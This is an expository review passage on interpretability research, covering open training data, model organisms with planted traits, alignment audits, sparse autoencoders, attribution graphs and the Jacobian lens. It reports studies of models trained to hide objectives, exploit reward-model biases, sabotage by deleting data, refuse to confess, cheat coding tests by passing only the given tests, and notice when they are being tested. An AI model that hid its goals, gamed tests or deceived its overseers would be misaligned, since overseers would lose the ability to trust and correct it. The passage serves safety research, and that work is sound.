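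Pythia's value as a model organism depends partly on whether researchers can lawfully obtain its training data, the Pile, because they need it to repeat the training. Some copies remain in use. Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models in the original data order for their 2026 paper, and Merullo and colleagues were able to search an index of the whole Pile. But a university may reasonably hesitate to store the books in the Pile, so researchers may not be able to rely on Pythia as a standard model organism.

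EleutherAI and its partners responded in 2025 with the Common Pile, about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 at the same size. Both Llama models date from 2023, so the comparison shows that openly licensed text can produce a useful research model, but not that it can match the current leading models. Researchers also can't treat the Common Pile models as Pythia with the books removed, because most of the other training text is different too.

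### Whether to require open data

The strongest reason to require open training data is that researchers can't test claims about why a feature developed without it. They also need the data to train the same network from new seeds, as van der Wal and colleagues did with Pythia, and to check whether a model has already seen the test questions, which nobody could do thoroughly in the dispute over Qwen2.5-Math.

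Biderman and colleagues argue that an explanation of how training produces a mechanism should cover every network trained that way, not just the one whose weights were studied. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training ends, and they think studying only finished models is a poor way to achieve this. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats explanation as the distinctive use of tracing data, because the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

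Researchers can answer many questions with only the weights, however. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects without seeing its training data. Ablation, activation patching and comparisons between model sizes work equally well when the data is not public. Strictly requiring public training data would also confine researchers to smaller and probably weaker models, since the largest Qwen3 is about seven times the size of the largest OLMo. That would be a serious drawback for anyone studying abilities that only the strongest models have.

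Some safety researchers object that they can't wait for a theory of training while companies are already deploying models. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame many recurring failures on the habit of patching finished models.

A sensible choice of model depends on the claim. Researchers studying what a head does can use any model with open weights. Researchers who attribute a head to a kind of data should use a fully open model and, where the budget allows, retrain it with and without that data, using random deletions as a control. Chen and colleagues' experiments took about 800 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford for models of this size. A network that the field adopts as a standard should be fully open, because nobody can predict which of these questions later researchers will ask.

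## Models trained to have a known trait

Safety researchers also use "model organism" in another sense, for a model fine-tuned on a chosen dataset to give it a particular trait, such as a hidden objective. They then test whether interpretability methods can find the trait. Researchers can also know in advance what there is to find in a toy network, but a planted trait has to be found in a full language model, among everything else the model can do.

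### Disease models and knockouts

This use of the term comes from *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023). Hubinger and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, were concerned that AI systems might deceive the people who train them. They had almost no evidence about whether this would happen, and a model that deceived people well would be hard to study because nobody would notice. So they proposed building deceptive models on purpose, to learn what causes deception and to test methods of catching it, including interpretability. Developers can also use such models to check their own audits. Anthropic did this in a blind audit, using three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data.

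In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this work to mouse studies in which researchers create a disease in the laboratory. They start from the disease and look for a way to produce it, whereas geneticists who make a knockout mouse disable a gene and see what changes, usually to learn what the gene normally does. A language model trained to favour one country's interests is like a disease model. The closest thing to a knockout is a model that skipped one stage of training, such as learning to refuse harmful requests.

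A trait that researchers train into a model with a few thousand examples may look different inside the model from the same trait arising by accident. In the same way, a mouse's tumour may differ from a human one because it has a different cause, even where the two species are alike. But researchers who suspect that ordinary training causes a trait can run similar training and see whether the trait appears.

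Hubinger and colleagues rank demonstrations by how realistic they are:

1. The model shows the behaviour after researchers train or prompt it to do so.
2. The behaviour appears in a training setup that makes it especially likely.
3. It appears in ordinary training.
4. It appears even though the training was meant to prevent it.

Most models with planted traits are at the first level, which shows only that the behaviour is possible.

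### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They trained the model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Developers train reward models to predict how people would rate a response, then use them to score a language model's answers during training. Because reward models have biases, a language model can earn high scores without giving better answers.

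*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model first learned about 52 biases from artificial documents. One was a preference for answers that end by recommending a film. Further training, including reinforcement learning, taught the model to exploit the biases and conceal its objective. Marks and colleagues left five biases out of this later training. If the model exploited those too, it had probably learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

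The four teams did not know the objective, but could look for it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

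The audit is weaker evidence for interpretability than the three successes suggest. The training data included documents that described the biases, so an auditor who found one would have had much of the answer. The sparse autoencoder used in the audit was also trained on those documents, which probably made it more likely to contain a relevant feature. With only four teams, differences in skill could explain part of the result.

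For the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Two tests that sometimes exposed the original model's biases had success rates close to zero on theirs. When Marks and colleagues had the original model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, and when they had it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving oddly, 11.4% did.

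The replication found one promising feature, using an autoencoder that was not trained on the documents. The feature was active when the model exploited several different biases, such as adding needless decimal places and encouraging people to vote. But the researchers already knew the objective and searched for the feature using prompts from the model's own training data. They ran no blind audit and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team without this information.

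### AuditBench

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that human audits are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take the same test again. The team used AI agents as auditors instead. AuditBench applies this approach to 56 models fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Its developers made four models for each behaviour. They trained each model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

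The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue.

Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

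In some of these failures, the tools found useful evidence but the agent didn't make good use of it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools, so the scores depend on the agent as well as the tools.

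### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Models with planted traits may be unusually easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven existing models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from artificial documents, and others gave bad medical or financial advice, expressed a love of cats or kept a word secret.

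The researchers ran each model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts unrelated to the trait. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

Averaging tends to cancel out differences specific to one text, leaving whatever fine-tuning added to every text. Minder and colleagues converted this average into tokens, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data. They also added the average to the model's activations while it generated text. When they did this to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

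An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before assistant training, although this difference also included everything the assistant training had changed. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

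Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every fine-tuning text is about baking, a model can predict those texts better by representing baking all the time. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activations that lay along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's values. All three then predicted the fine-tuning texts less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well with mixing.

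This casts doubt on earlier successes with such models. For example, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, uncovered secret words in them. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models of the same kind, so this may have been easier than finding a trait that developed during varied training. The hidden-objective audit used a model trained in several stages, which was not among the 33 models, so we can't tell how much this problem affected that audit.

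The bias could also matter for research on the traits themselves. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it misaligned more broadly. An earlier post on the same work leaves open whether this partly depends on how strong the bias is.

### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way researchers plant a trait affects how easy it is to find. They trained 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless traits: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, counting versions with and without unrelated data separately.

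| Training material | How it conveys the trait | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Conversations demonstrate it | With and without unrelated data |
| Documents | Texts such as news articles and advertisements refer to it indirectly | With and without unrelated data |
| Preference pairs | Training favours the response in each pair that shows it | With and without unrelated data |
| Integrated preference pairs | Pairs that show it form part of OLMo's own assistant-training data | One |

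The integrated version is meant to resemble a trait that developers introduce by accident.

A trait that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each trait appeared at similar rates in response to relevant prompts. Most rates were within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They also left some submarine models out of the main results because the models' ordinary outputs revealed the trait.

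They then measured how easily four methods could find each trait:

- An activation oracle answered questions about the activations, and an AI investigator guessed the trait from its answers.
- Steering added the average activation difference while the model wrote, and an investigator guessed the trait from the text.
- The logit lens converted the difference directly into probabilities for tokens, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the relevant ones.
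- The Jacobian lens did the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.

The results varied widely between models that showed the same trait about equally often. The training method that made a trait easiest to find also differed between traits. The integrated version was the most consistent, as it was generally the hardest or second hardest to interpret with oracles and steering, although the logit lens gave a different result for Italian food.

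Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, training a fresh model on the responses of one that already had the trait. The table gives the average share of oracle tests in which the investigator found the trait.

| Models | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated version only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from models trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
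| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that text written to plant a trait has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model trained on it. A distilled model learns only from another model's ordinary responses.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make traits harder to find. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but in their experiment mixing also weakened the false facts, which may explain part of the drop they saw.

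Shuffling the training data made little difference, though the researchers tested this only on the baking trait. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training method produced the most interpretable model, as did changing the source of the training text for the submarine trait. The integrated versions of the three traits were trained on data made in different ways, so it isn't clear how much of the variation between traits comes from the traits themselves. The models are also small, and none of the traits is dangerous. The study shows that a score on one planted model can be misleading, but its percentages may not apply to larger models.

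### Planted and unplanned traits

Defenders of planted traits can reply that an easy test is still useful. If a method can't find a trait that narrow training has made conspicuous, it is unlikely to find one that arose naturally. Szablewski and colleagues found that several methods had difficulty even with access to the original model for comparison, which auditors of a frontier model often lack.

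That reply works only if the planted trait is easier for the method to find, which may not always be true. The models in AuditBench learned not to confess, which could make them harder to expose through conversation than a model whose natural flaw nobody trained it to hide. A sparse autoencoder trained before fine-tuning may also lack a feature for a trait that fine-tuning added, but have one for a trait that developed earlier. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only when there is a specific reason to think the test was easy for it.

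Researchers can also make the training more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models that were trained in different ways, including by distillation, but show the trait equally strongly. This would catch methods that work for only one kind of training. Distilled models are a harder test but not necessarily a more realistic one, because nobody has shown that their traits resemble unplanned ones internally. Even the integrated version changes just one stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect traits from earlier stages to be harder to detect.

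Planted traits provide little evidence about how often a trait arises unplanned. One commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued that if researchers have to supply any of the behaviour, their experiments are not very informative about what models would do by themselves. Hubinger and colleagues' answer is to supply less and less of the behaviour and see whether it still appears. They add that if ordinary safety training removed deception from every model built to deceive, this would suggest that deception is less likely to survive in practice. They did not expect this result and already had some preliminary evidence against it.

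Auditors also cannot use their success rate on planted traits as the chance of catching an unplanned one. Unlike the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, an unplanned trait may be one that nobody has thought of. The AuditBench models also kept whatever faults Llama already had. An agent that reported one of those faults instead of the planted behaviour would have found a real problem, but the run would count as a failure.

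## Direct studies of frontier systems

An auditor looking for an unplanned fault in a current product has to study that product or something very like it. A developer's staff can study the product directly, using methods that researchers often tried first on much smaller networks. The results these staff publish are the best check on how far the methods, and the findings from them, apply to the systems people use.

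### Who can look inside

As of late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still have not released the weights of their main models, so only their staff can ablate attention heads or patch activations in them. Staff also have the training data and checkpoints, and can train variants of these models for experiments.

Outsiders mostly turn to large open-weight models, which are also hard to run. Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than a typical research GPU has. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service led from Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared machines. Researchers send it a short program specifying which activations to read or change, and it returns the results. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of open models, added Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in November 2025 and announced a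 collaboration with the Fabric in January 2026.

The gap is wider for methods that require training a second network on the first one's activations. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes. At the time, their public library for tracing circuits covered models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and its developers have since tested it on models of up to 14 billion. Anthropic had already used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

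Papers by lab staff also lag behind the labs' products. Within months of Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues were calling the model "then-frontier".

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of circuit methods on a large private model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how the model gets from the text of the right option to its letter when it answers multiple-choice questions, but not how it knows which option is right.

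Direct logit attribution, activation patching and inspection of attention patterns all worked on Chinchilla, although it is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. These methods pointed to a small set of attention heads and neuron banks that act directly on the output. Some of the heads, which the researchers called correct letter heads, attend to the letter of the right option and raise its score.

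It was harder to explain how these heads recognise the right letter. Their queries and keys seemed to encode position in a list, such as "third item". On ordinary questions, the researchers could greatly compress the heads' queries, keys and values without losing performance. But when they replaced the usual labels with random letters, list position explained only part of what the heads did. The researchers had used standard techniques to find the important parts and identify plausible roles for them, as others had in GPT-2 small, but they only partly understood how those parts worked.

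### Sparse autoencoders from one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Sparse autoencoders went from a toy network to a commercial product in less than a year. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried them on a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

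$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total feature strength. A larger $\lambda$ makes fewer features active at once but worsens the reconstruction. Because the transformer was so small, the researchers could train autoencoders of many sizes and examine individual features closely.

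*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied much the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models at the time.

| | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Activations studied | The layer's 512 neurons | The residual stream about halfway through the model |
| Features in the list | 512 to 131,072, with most analysis on 4,096 | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |
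| Examples of features | Arabic script, DNA sequences | The Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, flattery |

The method and some general findings carried over from the one-layer network to Claude. In both models, the features were easier to interpret than neurons, longer lists of features divided broad features into narrower ones, and increasing a feature's activation changed the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Many of Claude's features were much more abstract than those of the one-layer network. The bridge feature, for example, responded to text in several languages and to photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

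The researchers did not get a full account of Claude. Their autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, only about 12 million of the 34 million features became active in a test sample. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They also studied only one point in the model, so they could say what Claude represents there but not how earlier layers computed it.

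Researchers now generally treat sparse autoencoders as one useful but imperfect tool. Lindsey and colleagues recommend them for generating hypotheses, because they reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But training a new autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and two that differ only in their random seeds can share less than half of their features.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits using only neurons. Unlike autoencoders, neurons need no extra training, and everyone who downloads a model gets the same ones. Researchers are still working on autoencoders, and Neuronpedia now offers a set for Gemma 4.

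### Attribution graphs in small open models

To trace how a model computes something, Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced on an 18-layer language model. The method has three main steps:

1. The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict a neuron bank's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.
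2. For a single prompt, they replace the neuron banks with the transcoder. They add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep the strongest connections.

Anthropic used these graphs for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one that found two pathways for addition. Other groups then built their own versions and applied them to small open models. Research usually moves from small models to commercial ones, but here researchers studied the commercial model first. Lindsey and colleagues report that the later work reproduced many of the original findings.

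The clearest case is two-step reasoning. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", as Claude had. The graph also showed shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, so Gemma did not rely on the intermediate step alone.

The evidence on rhyme is less clear. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", the small models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a few for the rhyme itself. The models might work this way, or the transcoder might have split one rhyme feature into several.

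Goodfire, an interpretability company, revisited GPT-2's greater-than task. Its graph contained features that raise the probability of later years, consistent with Hanna and colleagues' circuit. But many of the features respond only to a narrow range of years, and one promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's researchers think the results may reflect differences in how transcoders break up a computation. If so, some of the disagreement with the older circuit comes from the method.

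The examples from small models that Lindsey and colleagues list do not include other findings from Claude, such as how it plans ahead and avoids making up answers. They say the mechanisms in small models are often "less 'exciting'" than those in Haiku, partly because the behaviours are simpler.

The graphs also leave out a lot. One measure of coverage is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. This share was about 72% for one set of GPT-2 transcoders. Further training brought their predictions closer to GPT-2's own but reduced coverage slightly, to 70.5%, so a replacement can get better at copying a model's answers while its graphs explain less of them.

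A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. The graphs for addition show features that work like entries in a lookup table, but they do not show the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

### The Jacobian lens and the workspace in Claude

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied production models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They checked key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

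Their tool, the Jacobian lens, asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ also changes the final layer at that position and later ones. The researchers measured this effect on 1,000 passages and averaged it into one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

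The researchers then multiplied an activation by $J_\ell$ and converted the result into scores for words, as the model does at its last layer. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage. Because every word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, researchers can also edit an activation by adding a word's direction, removing it or swapping it for another word's.

The calculation "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7" shows how this works. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens read 21, then 42, then 49. These numbers might have been by-products that the model never used, so the researchers changed them:

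| Change in the activations | Answer that became much more likely | Calculation it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 swapped for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 swapped for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" swapped for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Replacing an intermediate result with 63 led to a different answer depending on which result was replaced, which is good evidence that later layers compute with these values. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen in a form that the lens cannot decode.

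Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped one part of the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

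Other processing hardly depended on this small part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude identified the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish. They compare the lens directions to the "global workspace" of a neuroscientific theory, in which the brain makes a thought conscious by making it available to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

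The agreement between the Claude models is fairly weak evidence about language models in general, because one company made them all. The study did not include small models, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not know whether such models have a smaller workspace, a less reliable one or none. One hint that size matters is that larger Claude models were generally better at holding a concept in mind, when told to, while copying an unrelated sentence.

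They published their code, however, and the lens needs only ten passages to beat earlier tools of its kind. Anthropic invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), in which Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another developer. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but suspects that some of the finer details may not hold in other models.

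To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". Alternatively, it might combine a general direction for French things with one for capitals, without taking two steps. In Claude's middle layers, swapping "France" changed the answer much more often than swapping "Paris", which suggests that the model takes two steps. On some of Nanda's prompts for Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation, that the model combines directions, is harder to rule out there.

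Some of the workspace's apparent properties may also come from the Jacobian lens itself. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts. They argue that this preference explains earlier results with the lens, but take no position on whether it has anything to do with a workspace. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines the question in a different design, which runs the same layers several times.

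Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the structure is already present in Claude before assistant training, but they do not know how early in pretraining it appears or whether it appears suddenly. Checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo could show when it forms, at least on tasks that those models can do.

### Production models or small ones

Nanda's team has favoured current models and practical tasks since it turned to "pragmatic" interpretability in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues similarly want the field to put more effort into using its existing tools and less into perfecting them. Others reply that only small networks, such as ARC's, allow an explanation that is complete and can be checked.

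The pragmatists' best evidence is that some behaviours of practical interest appear in capable models, where researchers can change them without fully explaining them. One such behaviour is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found an autoencoder feature in Claude that was most active on scientific prose, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical writing". The Jacobian lens instead associated it with "fake" and "suspicious". When they suppressed the feature in a test involving blackmail, Claude remarked that the scenario was artificial in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

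They also used the workspace idea to design a new kind of training. If the model reasons with things it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. They took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on ethical answers to that question. They then tested it without the question, on tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, where 1 is the most dishonest, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

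On a second test, with role-plays that included instructions to deceive, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the relevant directions raised it only to 0.23, and also made the original model worse. The explanation is therefore less complete for this test, though the training worked on both tests.

Defenders of small networks can point out that these studies leave much of the model unexplained. The lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built attribution graphs from these directions, most of the influence on the answer passed through the part of the activations that the directions don't explain. They do not claim that monitoring the workspace is enough to catch a misaligned model, because a harmful behavior that training had made automatic might bypass it. By contrast, ARC's account of its ten-parameter network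 was complete enough to predict the error rate.

Researchers have not yet shown that completely explaining small networks can lead to methods useful for products. ARC's work has not got far beyond networks with 32 parameters. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are a possible middle ground, but they are hard to scale up while keeping them interpretable.

Researchers also rarely have known answers for testing tools on production models, as they do with toy networks. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared AI auditors that used the lens, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in sentences. Auditors using the lens did modestly better than those using autoencoders on four items and worse on one. The researchers had no independent record of what Claude was representing, so they treated the third tool's findings as the right answers, though they acknowledge that this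 tool may be unreliable.

Models with planted traits partly solve this problem. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even where the answers looked normal. However, planted traits may be unusually easy to read.
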